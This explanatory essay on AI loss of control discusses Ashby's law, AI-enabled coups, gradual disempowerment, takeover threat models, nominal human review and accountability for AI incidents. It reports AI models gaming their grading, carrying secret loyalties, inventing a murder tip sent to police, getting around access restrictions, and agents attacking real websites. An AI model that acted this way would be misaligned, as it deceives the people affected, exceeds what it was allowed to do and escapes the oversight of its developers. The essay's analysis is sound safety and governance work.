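*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. It gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because they can't cook. On this definition, control has levels. For example, the directors of a chain can decide whether it opens shops in France without knowing today's milk price. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, for example if faulty ordering software leaves a city without food.

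### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Hillis relied on Ashby's law of requisite variety when he claimed that no individual can control a large organisation. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, published the law in 1956. It concerns regulators, which are anything meant to keep something else on course, such as a thermostat or a chief executive. A regulator's variety is the number of different responses it can make.

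Imagine a table with a row for every disturbance that could occur and a column for every response. Each cell gives the outcome of one response to one disturbance. The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so making the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. Now suppose there are 1,000 disturbances and only 10 responses. The regulator has to pick one cell in every row, so it must use at least one of the columns 100 times or more, and the cells it picks there all contain different outcomes. However well it chooses,

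*number of outcomes ≥ disturbances ÷ responses = 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100*

To get the same outcome every time, the regulator would need 1,000 responses. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) expresses the law using entropy, a measure of variety from information theory. For a given range of disturbances, the smallest possible variety of outcomes falls only if the regulator's variety rises.

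So if a company can get into a million situations and its chief executive can do only a few hundred things, she can't control everything in it. But like the founder who cares only about market share, she may not need to. A milk delivery can fail in 1,000 ways, from a flat tyre to a flooded motorway, and a shop that keeps two days' milk in reserve will still have full shelves after nearly all of them. If she cares only about full shelves, keeping that reserve is a single response that leads to the same outcome nearly every time, and the law's assumption no longer holds.

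Some responses are also much bigger than others. *Special Operations Forces* (2016), which applies control theory to military units, points out that good control depends on scale as well as variety, because a body needs different defences against dangers of very different sizes. The owners of an automated company might have only a few responses, but these could include replacing the AI model that runs it or cutting off its electricity. Either might stop a disaster, though they would be no use for correcting a small error such as a rude letter to a customer.

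However, the owners would have to be willing to use their rights. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do. If switching off the agents would empty every shop within days, the directors may never do it, in which case their right to do so adds nothing to their effective variety.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites Ashby's law in asking whether people could control a superintelligence, and notes that perfect control may be unattainable even for relatively simple systems. Ministers don't have perfect control of their departments either, and the definition Chin and colleagues use requires only that people reliably get what they set out to get.

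Leaders usually make up for their limited variety of responses by relying on other people's. Ten managers with ten responses each have ten billion possible combinations of responses. According to *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), the management theorist Stafford Beer applied Ashby's law to whole organisations, which need enough variety to stay viable. But the managers have aims of their own. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that can't steer every lorry itself, so it sets rules and bonuses that make the drivers likely to do what it wants, though they can still refuse. Software could give a leader the same variety without her needing its agreement.

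### People who can refuse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and that this limits what a government can do. If it does too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders.

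Most resistance is less dramatic. A clerk can lose a file, an engineer can tell a journalist what the company is building, and a cashier can let a pensioner return a kettle a day late. In his chapter in *Possible Minds*, Hillis wrote that employees who break the rules to help someone have a "humanizing" influence, but he warned against crediting the organisation with their empathy. He once complimented a chief executive on the company's contribution to a relief effort, and the executive replied, seriously, that they had decided to do more of that "to make our brand more likeable".

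Hillis thought companies and governments try to appear to share people's goals because they can't function without people's cooperation. A company with no staff would still try to get customers to like its brand, but it would have no employees whose cooperation it needed.

People inside a government can stop a seizure of power by refusing orders, but they can also carry one out. During the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters told an elite KGB unit to prepare an assault on the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. But the plotters were insiders too, including the Soviet president's deputy, his defence minister and the head of the KGB.

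Replacing people with machines would make secrets easier to keep. Suppose an illegal plan needs 100 people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If 100 copies of one AI model replace them, the copies may all make the same choice. If they do, and the chance of a leak is again 5 per cent, the plan has a 95 per cent chance of staying secret. This calculation exaggerates the difference, because conspirators influence each other and copies that receive different information won't always agree. Still, 100 copies of one model are a weaker check than 100 people, unless the model is very likely to refuse.

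A developer could try to make a model very likely to refuse illegal orders. People have carried out appalling orders throughout history, often in large numbers, and a model that reliably refused would be an improvement on many armies. It would have no career to protect and no family for anyone to threaten. But whoever controls the training decides what every copy will refuse and can change it with an update, whereas nobody can change the consciences of a whole civil service that way.

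Even if machines did all the thinking and judging, technicians and miners could refuse to keep them running for as long as the machines needed their physical work. But they would be a poor replacement for the clerks as a check on the system, because a technician who changes a fan doesn't know what the system has decided. She can't leak a decision or refuse to carry it out, and can only refuse to keep the whole system running.

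### Power seized by a few people

Until now, anyone trying to take over a state has needed many helpers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to do it, and describes three ways AI could reduce the need for helpers.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its models to serve one person while they appeared to serve everyone, and if those models helped build later ones, they could pass that loyalty on. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers.

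A secret loyalty would be the hardest of these to detect, because a government might buy the model in good faith and install it throughout the army. Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several independent institutions have access to the most capable systems.

However, a coup also requires physical force. An AI system can write an excellent plan for arresting supreme court judges, but at the end of 2026 people would still have to make the arrests, and they could refuse. This makes a coup without human helpers unlikely until armies have capable robots. A coup with fewer helpers could come sooner, because a leader whose AI does the planning and surveillance needs only a few hundred loyal people instead of many thousands.

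The plotters' opponents would also have AI. If a parliament and the courts can use systems about as good as the government's, a coup may be no easier than it is now. That depends on how far ahead the best system is. A lead of a few months would matter much more if automated research had greatly accelerated progress.

In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant remarked that a successful coup would be some evidence that alignment works, since the AI would have taken over a country and handed it to the person who asked. The same participant thought that an attempt would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. This is persuasive, because a plotter who does without officers who might refuse to help him also loses the people who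 might notice that his AI was about to betray him.

Some concentration of power might nevertheless be useful. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, worried that superintelligence could lead to the discovery of a cheap device that could destroy humanity, or to a race in which developers neglected safety. They suggested improving global governance. They also suggested that it could be worth preferring paths of development that give one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world in an emergency, for instance by centralising control of a dangerous technology.

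If such a device existed, this would be a serious argument. But an actor powerful enough to stop every dangerous project in the world could also stop an election, and nobody could remove it if it turned out to be a bad choice.

### Gradual loss of influence by everyone

People could also lose their influence without anybody seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems rely on people's work and thinking, so they have to keep people fed, educated and fairly cooperative. They think this reliance is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

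Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and pay for labour has been close to 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Shops sell what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. If AI did the work, wages would stop reaching most households, and only government redistribution on an unprecedented scale could replace them.

Governments need taxpayers. States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lived on taxes from AI profits to behave much the same. It would also need fewer human soldiers and officials.

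They think people might not be able to stop this. A company that insists on human approval for everything may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on it may fear falling behind its rivals. Voters could ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI would have more and more money to influence the state.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If the economy grows 100-fold while household spending only doubles, households that once bought 70 per cent of everything will buy 1.4 per cent. This is relative disempowerment, and it might feel like prosperity because people are twice as rich as before. It becomes absolute if AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford to live.

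People can keep political influence without being economically necessary. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government still listens to its citizens. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments take great care not to upset them because they vote.

In both examples, though, the state still depends on people's obedience. A government that tried to ignore an election would need the help of the police and the officials who count the votes. Norway and its pensioners therefore show that people can keep their influence when the state doesn't need their money, but not that they can keep it when the state doesn't need anyone's obedience.

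*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The objection has some merit, because AI companies depend on customers, courts and a working electricity grid. If the economy or the state began to collapse, the companies might not be able to pay for the next model. But this applies mainly to absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, the economy keeps growing, so the companies would not run short of money.

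Hillis was more hopeful. In the discussion after his talk *Emergences*, he compared people in large organisations to cells in a body, which he thought were generally better off for being part of one, even though most had to give up reproducing. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was a lot to give up. The comparison also fails for a superintelligence made only of machines. A body has to feed its cells because it is made of them, but a machine that did its own thinking and repairs would have no such reason to look after people.

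Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that dependence on people protects people, and that AI will weaken this protection. How much it would weaken is much less certain. They give no rate at which people would lose influence, and a society that noticed the problem early could distribute shares in AI companies or reserve certain offices for people. They accept that some measures might slow or avert the process, but say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

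### Takeover by the system itself

A machine might also take power for itself. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) explains the worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A system that aimed for high scores would have a reason to take control of whoever does the grading and to stop anyone from switching it off.

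Vaid's experiments, in which most agents copied a teammate's accepted cheat, support the part about gaming. Overthrowing a government is far more extreme than cheating on a programming test, and nobody has observed a model attempting it. Christiano's warning deserves attention because few people know more about how this training works, but it is one expert's judgment, and "high risk" doesn't specify a probability.

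Machines will probably still need people's physical work in three years, but that doesn't rule out a takeover. Human rulers have always depended on other people's work. A machine could likewise rule through people who feared it, worked for pay, or believed it governed better than earlier rulers. It would then head a hybrid organisation in which people did the physical work.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler describes superintelligence as "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a task, and rejects the picture of a single mind with its own plans. A translation service could be far better than any human translator without needing political power. Other services could develop new ones, including better tools for AI research. Together, the services could do everything expected of a superintelligence, while people would still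 decide which tasks to request.

On this view there is little demand for an independent machine that modifies itself, because the services would already do its work by the time anyone could build one. Drexler also thinks competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions. An air-defence system may have to respond faster than any officer can think, but a government deciding whether to go to war can usually take a day to read the AI's analysis before making the decision itself. People could also guide and monitor AI research from outside, without approving each step.

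If Drexler is right, people can keep authority over a system even when nobody is inside it. The AI services he describes could qualify as a pure machine superintelligence.

Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind. They may all be right, but about different decisions. If the supermarket's directors reserve ten of the day's million decisions for themselves, they lose hardly any time. How much control they keep depends on where their options come from. If the system offers them three plans for the coming year, it has already rejected all the others, and by Ashby's law they have only three responses. Drexler argues that developers needn't train advisers to get their advice accepted, but he admits that competition may favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages".

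He also lists many risks in his own model. Services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and he thinks researchers need to study further how to prevent a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent. Since 2019, developers have built general agents that work on long tasks, which is closer to the picture he rejected. But people still give them the tasks, as OpenAI's staff did with the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes.

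Drexler's model addresses the danger of a machine with its own goals much better than it addresses the danger of a coup, because a would-be dictator would want a large set of capable services that do whatever their owner asks.

### Territory and Hillis's four scenarios

It isn't obvious which government has authority over such machines, whoever directs them. Hillis observed in his chapter that a state claims authority over a territory and a monopoly on the use of force within it. This made sense when nearly everyone spent their life in one country. Multinational companies already fit the system badly, because they rely on states to settle their disputes and different states settle them differently.

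Hillis expected machine superintelligences to fit even worse, since they need not be tied to any one country. Suppose a court orders the supermarket's AI system to stop. Officials can switch it off if all of its computers are in the court's country, but if copies are running in six countries, five other governments have to agree, and one of them may be earning a lot of money from the electricity the system uses.

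He went too far when he added that they need not be tied to "any particular physical resources at all". A system needs chips, and the chips are always in somebody's territory, although the system can avoid depending on a single state.

Hillis imagined four ways in which machine superintelligences might relate to the existing hybrid ones:

| Whose goals the machines serve | What Hillis expected |
|---|---|
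| Individual states | American and Chinese AIs compete for resources on behalf of their countries, and may influence their own governments to get a larger share |
| Companies | Companies that keep control of their machines' goals become more powerful and autonomous than states, which depend on them for AI |
| The machines themselves | They compete with states and companies, perhaps after merging into one, and treat people as tools, minor annoyances or irrelevant |
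| Humanity as a whole | Individuals gain abilities that only companies and states have now, which restores some of the balance between them |

In 2019 he thought the world was heading for the second scenario. He guessed that Google owned the most powerful collection of machines and that Amazon, Baidu, Microsoft, Facebook, Apple and IBM might not be far behind. Companies still build the leading systems, including two that weren't on his list, OpenAI and Anthropic. But they have not become more powerful than states. The American government can still tell a chip company which customers it may sell to, so the situation at the end of 2026 is a mixture of the first two scenarios.

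Neither of those scenarios specifies who inside the state or the company gives the orders. "American AI" could mean systems that answer to Congress and the courts, or systems that answer to one person in the White House. Control of human officials depends partly on whom they are willing to obey, while control of machines depends on how somebody has set them up. A coup could therefore happen within either scenario, and the scenario's label would still apply.

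Hillis called the fourth scenario exciting and plausible, because people have some choice in what they build and a long history of using technology to extend their own abilities. Those are reasons to think it possible, but he also noted that companies and states pay for most of the computing. An assistant that runs on a company's computers can help its user against other companies, and perhaps against the state, but the company running it can change it at any time.

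### What governments have reserved to people

In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports a more specific claim by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that commitment.

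Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

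| Proposal | What it would reserve to people | Status | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's account of the talks | Control of AI in general | A statement of principle | Which people, and how much control |
| Bessent's account of the talks | Some part in every military decision made with AI | A spoken claim, absent from the written statements | Whether the person can refuse |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Everything that only a superintelligence could take over | A bill before Congress | What other countries build |

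Bessent's word "involved" is much weaker than "in the loop", which describes an officer who can reject each target. An officer who switches the system on in the morning is arguably involved in everything it does that day, and so is one who must approve a target every ten seconds without time to check any of them. By Ashby's law, an officer who can only press "approve" cannot regulate the system, because they have only one possible response.

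"Human control" can also mean control by very few people. If a president commanded an army of obedient machines, the army would be under human control, but it would have no soldiers who could refuse an order. The two accounts of the talks therefore address the danger that machines will take power, but do little about the danger that a small group will use machines to take it. To prevent that, governments would have to specify how many people, in which separate institutions, must agree before a system acts.

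The bill would reduce all three dangers in the United States, because nobody can misuse or lose control of a superintelligence that hasn't been built. It would not bind China, and a country that kept to such a ban might worry that others would not. The bill would also have to define what it bans. According to the Reason article's headline, it would criminalise today's AI. A broad definition of a precursor might well do that, while a narrow one might let companies stop just short of what it covers and wait.

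In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. That ban has a similar problem, because AI already writes most of the code at some leading laboratories while people direct it. A law would have to specify how much of the research people must still do, or which decisions they must still make. It could easily require a person to approve each new training run, but the approval would give people little control unless that person understood the system and was free to refuse.

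## Who answers for what the system does

If a law required someone to approve every training run, the public would at least know whom to ask when something went wrong. Accountability is the duty to explain an action, bear its consequences and put it right. In a company of people, it usually falls on someone who took part in the decision. If a supermarket buyer kept ordering from a contaminated dairy, the head of food safety could ask him why and make him stop. If AI agents placed the orders, she would still have to answer to customers, but she might not hear about the dairy before they did.

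### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for an event only if they knew the relevant facts and could control what happened.
2. Nobody has this knowledge and control over a particular act of a learning machine.
3. Therefore nobody is to blame for such an act.

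Matthias thought that the operating manual settles who is responsible for what an older machine does. It describes what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the results of normal use and the manufacturer answers if the machine does something else. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame, unless the candle exploded. No manual can describe a learning machine this precisely, because the machine changes as it works. In one of his examples, a lift learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this or ordered it to. The manufacturer can't remove all such mistakes, because the lift learns by trying things and some of them turn out badly.

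Premise 1 is too strict as it stands. A driver who never looks in his mirror can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know about the cyclist, because he should have looked. A person also doesn't need control at the last moment to be responsible. A man who drives home drunk may have very little control of the car, but he did have control when he ordered the drinks. The premise is plausible only if knowing about a risk counts as knowledge and being able to avoid it counts as control.

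That reading makes premise 2 much harder to defend. The lift's engineers couldn't have predicted the wait on the 34th floor, but tests would have shown them that long waits happen, and they could have added a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias dismissed such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine will make no errors, but blame doesn't depend on a guarantee. A restaurant that knows its fridge fails once a month can't predict which customer will fall ill, but it is still to blame if it does nothing.

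Unlike the lift, most of today's models stop learning when training ends, so a developer can test the same model that customers will use. Such testing helps less with agents, which keep notes, use tools and get into situations that the tests didn't cover.

Matthias partly anticipated the usual reply to him, that developers and owners chose to deploy the machine. He wrote that a lift company might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but there may have been no safer kind to sell. He also discussed a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. A false alarm harms a healthy patient, but using the program was right, and Matthias thought that society as a whole had accepted the risk.

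That example is convincing, and it shows that, despite the reply, a gap remains when it was reasonable to deploy the system and nobody could have prevented the particular harm with sensible precautions. The patient is then in much the same position as someone injured in a well-performed operation, who needs an explanation and perhaps compensation, even though nobody is to blame. But if a company releases a system it has barely tested, its managers are responsible, because they knew they were taking a risk and could have waited.

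The reply becomes weaker as machines make more of the decisions. Suppose the supermarket's directors approve a system that spends three years designing its own successors and opening 200 shops. Their approval may be the only human decision behind millions of acts, most of which they could not have imagined. They might deserve blame for approving a system they could not inspect, but hardly for a particular lorry that went to the wrong town. After an accident people expect an account of what happened, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that this is harder to give for a more complex system. In a hybrid organisation, investigators can at least interview the people who were there.

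### Moral crumple zones

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this mistake after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a human operator who takes the blame protects the machine's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and left the flying to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring computers. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. News reports concentrated on the pilots'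 confusion, but Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. This aircraft still had the old ones.

Elish does not deny that the operators in her cases made mistakes. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, they switched off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter. She objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error, and hardly ever the designer's or the manager's. Aviation rules encourage this. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under that standard.

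Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents because of a software error. The technicians could not have known, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. By the time newspapers reported the accidents, months of investigation had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed right after a well-publicised accident, especially if they seemed able to prevent it.

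An Uber test car fits this description, though imperfectly. In 2018 it killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. Its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that her phone had distracted her, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine for hours in case she suddenly had to intervene, which people do badly.

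An organisation run entirely by machines would have nobody to answer for what it does, so its owners might want to hire someone for that purpose. A director who signed whatever the system produced would not improve its performance but could resign after a scandal. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humanwashing* that companies already use the phrase "human in the loop" to make systems sound safer than they are. They add that certain rights under European data protection law apply only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company can therefore gain from adding a clerk, even one who approves everything. British regulators say the clerk's involvement must be meaningful, but a customer refused a loan can't see how long the clerk spent on the decision.

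### When review becomes nominal

Reviewers can't control a system if they have no time to look at what it does. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and each takes one action a minute, which makes 600,000 actions an hour. The number of reviewers it needs on duty is

*reviewers = actions per hour × share reviewed × seconds per review ÷ 3,600*

If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each action, checking every action takes 5,000 reviewers at a time. To keep that many on duty day and night, the company would have to employ about 21,000 people working 40 hours a week. Checking a 1 per cent sample takes only 50 reviewers at a time.

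| Reviewers on duty | Share of actions they review | Time for each action |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100% | 30 seconds |
| 500 | 100% | 3 seconds |
| 50 | 100% | 0.3 seconds |
| 50 | 1% | 30 seconds |

With three seconds per action, a reviewer might notice a payment with too many zeros. With 0.3 seconds, review is nominal, although the company could still truthfully claim that a person had approved every action. In the last row the reviewers do real work, but checking a sample is a good way to find repeated mistakes and a bad way to prevent a single disaster. The reviewers have only a 1 per cent chance of seeing any given harmful act, and probably see it after it has taken effect. But if the agents make the same mistake 300 times, the chance that the sample includes at least one example is about 95 per cent.

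A sensible company would have people review only the actions that matter most. If one in 1,000 is risky, the same 50 reviewers can spend five minutes on each. But at this speed, software will have to identify the risky ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* shows the scale involved. Reading that many transcripts at 30 seconds each would take one person about 2,000 working years. Using AI to read them brings back the evaluation problem, because the company then relies on a system whose own mistakes are hard to notice.

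### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A medical pilot in Utah shows what a planned reduction in human review looks like. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes an AI system from a company called Nolla Health, which since October 5 has been able to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Oversight decreases in three stages:

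| Patients | What the physician does | What the physician can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription | A wrong prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | Further harm to the same patient, and repeats |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Repeats, if the sample includes the mistake |

Only the physician in the first row is in the loop, because the patient may already be using the cream when the physician in the second row reviews the case. Reducing review as evidence accumulates is reasonable, and hospitals treat junior doctors similarly. But 500 patients provide evidence mainly about common mistakes. A mistake that affects one patient in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of not occurring in the first 100 patients, and one that affects one in 1,000 has a 61 per cent chance of not occurring in the first 500.

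Suppose that in the final stage the system treats 1,000 patients a week and the physician checks 50. If the system makes a certain mistake with one patient in 100, each week's sample has about a 40 per cent chance of including an example. Over four weeks the chance rises to 87 per cent, but by then about 40 patients have received the wrong treatment. That may be acceptable for acne, where most mistakes are mild, but it would not be for heart medicine. Success in this pilot would therefore be weak evidence that the same stages suit other drugs.

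The change also affects who can explain a bad decision. A physician who approved a prescription can give her reasons for it. Once she only checks samples, she can explain how she chose them, but it would be unfair to blame her for a prescription she never saw. The company is then the natural party to answer for it, and the state might share the responsibility because it approved the stages.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

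On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site that collects information about murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to remember someone who matched a description. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

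The website's records had the tip marked as spam, and it never reached an investigator. A filter stopped the harm, but nobody in Philadelphia knew that a machine had made up the tip. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's call to the police to October 7, 81 days later. Without that call, the police would probably never have found out.

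Two days after the call, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described other cases in which Claude had run commands on a server through a software flaw, or found ways around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token. Anthropic had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House, and it judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It said it was changing its training, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials met the company's representatives. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

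Anthropic therefore explained the act and took steps to prevent another, which is a large part of accountability, but it faced few consequences beyond criticism. Accountability was weaker because the company responsible for the act was also the only party able to discover it, and it decided which details to publish. It did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems.

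There was no real responsibility gap. Anyone who sends an agent to random websites with instructions to do things there can foresee that some sites will have forms and that strangers will take the answers seriously, even though nobody at Anthropic could have known that Claude would write to this police department about this murder. Anthropic could have blocked the agent from submitting forms.

### Liability, oversight and reporting

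Governments have several ways to make somebody answer for an AI system. The table applies the main ones to the Philadelphia tip.

| Remedy | Who answers | Likely effect on the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The developer, by paying for harm | Very little, because nobody suffered a clear financial loss |
| Mandatory human oversight | The reviewer and the reviewer's employer | Could have stopped it, if someone had checked each form first |
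| Incident reporting | The developer, to a regulator | Probably none, because the harm was too small |
| Independent audits | The developer, to an auditor | Might have revealed earlier that agents could submit forms on real sites |
| Legal personhood | The AI system | None, because Claude has no money and can't change its own training |

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. This deals with the responsibility gap, because the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone knew or controlled anything. It also gives developers a reason to be careful. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing £50,000 of damage, the expected cost is 5 pence per action, or £30,000 an hour for the company with 10,000 agents. A safety check that costs a penny per action and halves the risk would pay for itself.

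The incentive fails when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. A company worth £1 billion loses no more from a £100 billion catastrophe than from a £1 billion one. Compulsory insurance would help up to a point, but no insurer could cover the worst outcomes people fear from superintelligence. Victims also have to show which system harmed them, and that may be impossible unless the developer keeps good records. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it. Critics quoted by Wilson and colleagues thought it left victims with too much to prove. A revised directive on product liability counts software as a product and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, but victims generally have to show that the product was defective.

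Mandatory oversight is meant to prevent the harm instead. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. These requirements are good for a system that makes a few hundred decisions a day, but no design can give 50 people time to consider 600,000 decisions an hour. Wilson and colleagues quote Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who argues that oversight rules can let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". When that happens, the overseers become the kind of scapegoat that Elish describes.

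American states have relied more on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises the main laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue.

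California's definition of a critical incident focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a false tip in a spam folder almost certainly falls outside it. Small incidents can still be informative, because an agent that wrongly submits one form could do the same with a more important one. The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that doesn't look for incidents will discover few. Independent audits could correct this by checking how hard developers look. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors face the same limits of time and understanding as other reviewers, but they can examine the monitoring system instead of every action.

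### The EU's research exemption

Laws that apply to products may not cover a system that causes harm before anyone sells it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. In Anthropic's case, The Next Web reports, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. All the incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, which might also have to answer for them.

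By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On December 4, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report, it was planning formal investigations that could begin that month. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

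Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents at all, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A test that was supposed to stay inside a simulation doesn't fit that definition well, even if it led to an attack on a real company's website.

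The lawyers' reading therefore has some support in the text, but it would be strange if a developer that carefully planned a trial on the real internet had legal duties while one that connected its agents by mistake had none. The exemption is meant to let researchers experiment without the burdens that come with selling a product, and people outside the experiment gain nothing from it when an agent attacks them. The exemption is also a weaker defence for any model that was already on sale, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was when it wrote to the police.

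Neither side has tested its reading in court. The dispute will matter more as AI does more of the research on AI, because a system could then act for months inside a laboratory before its developer sold anything. Other laws would still apply, including those on negligence and computer crime, but computer-crime laws usually require intent, so prosecutors would again have to find a person who had it.

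### Companies without members

Some lawyers have proposed making the AI system itself answerable for what it does. A legal person can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and need not be human. *From Slaves to Synths?* gives temples in India and a river in New Zealand as examples. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

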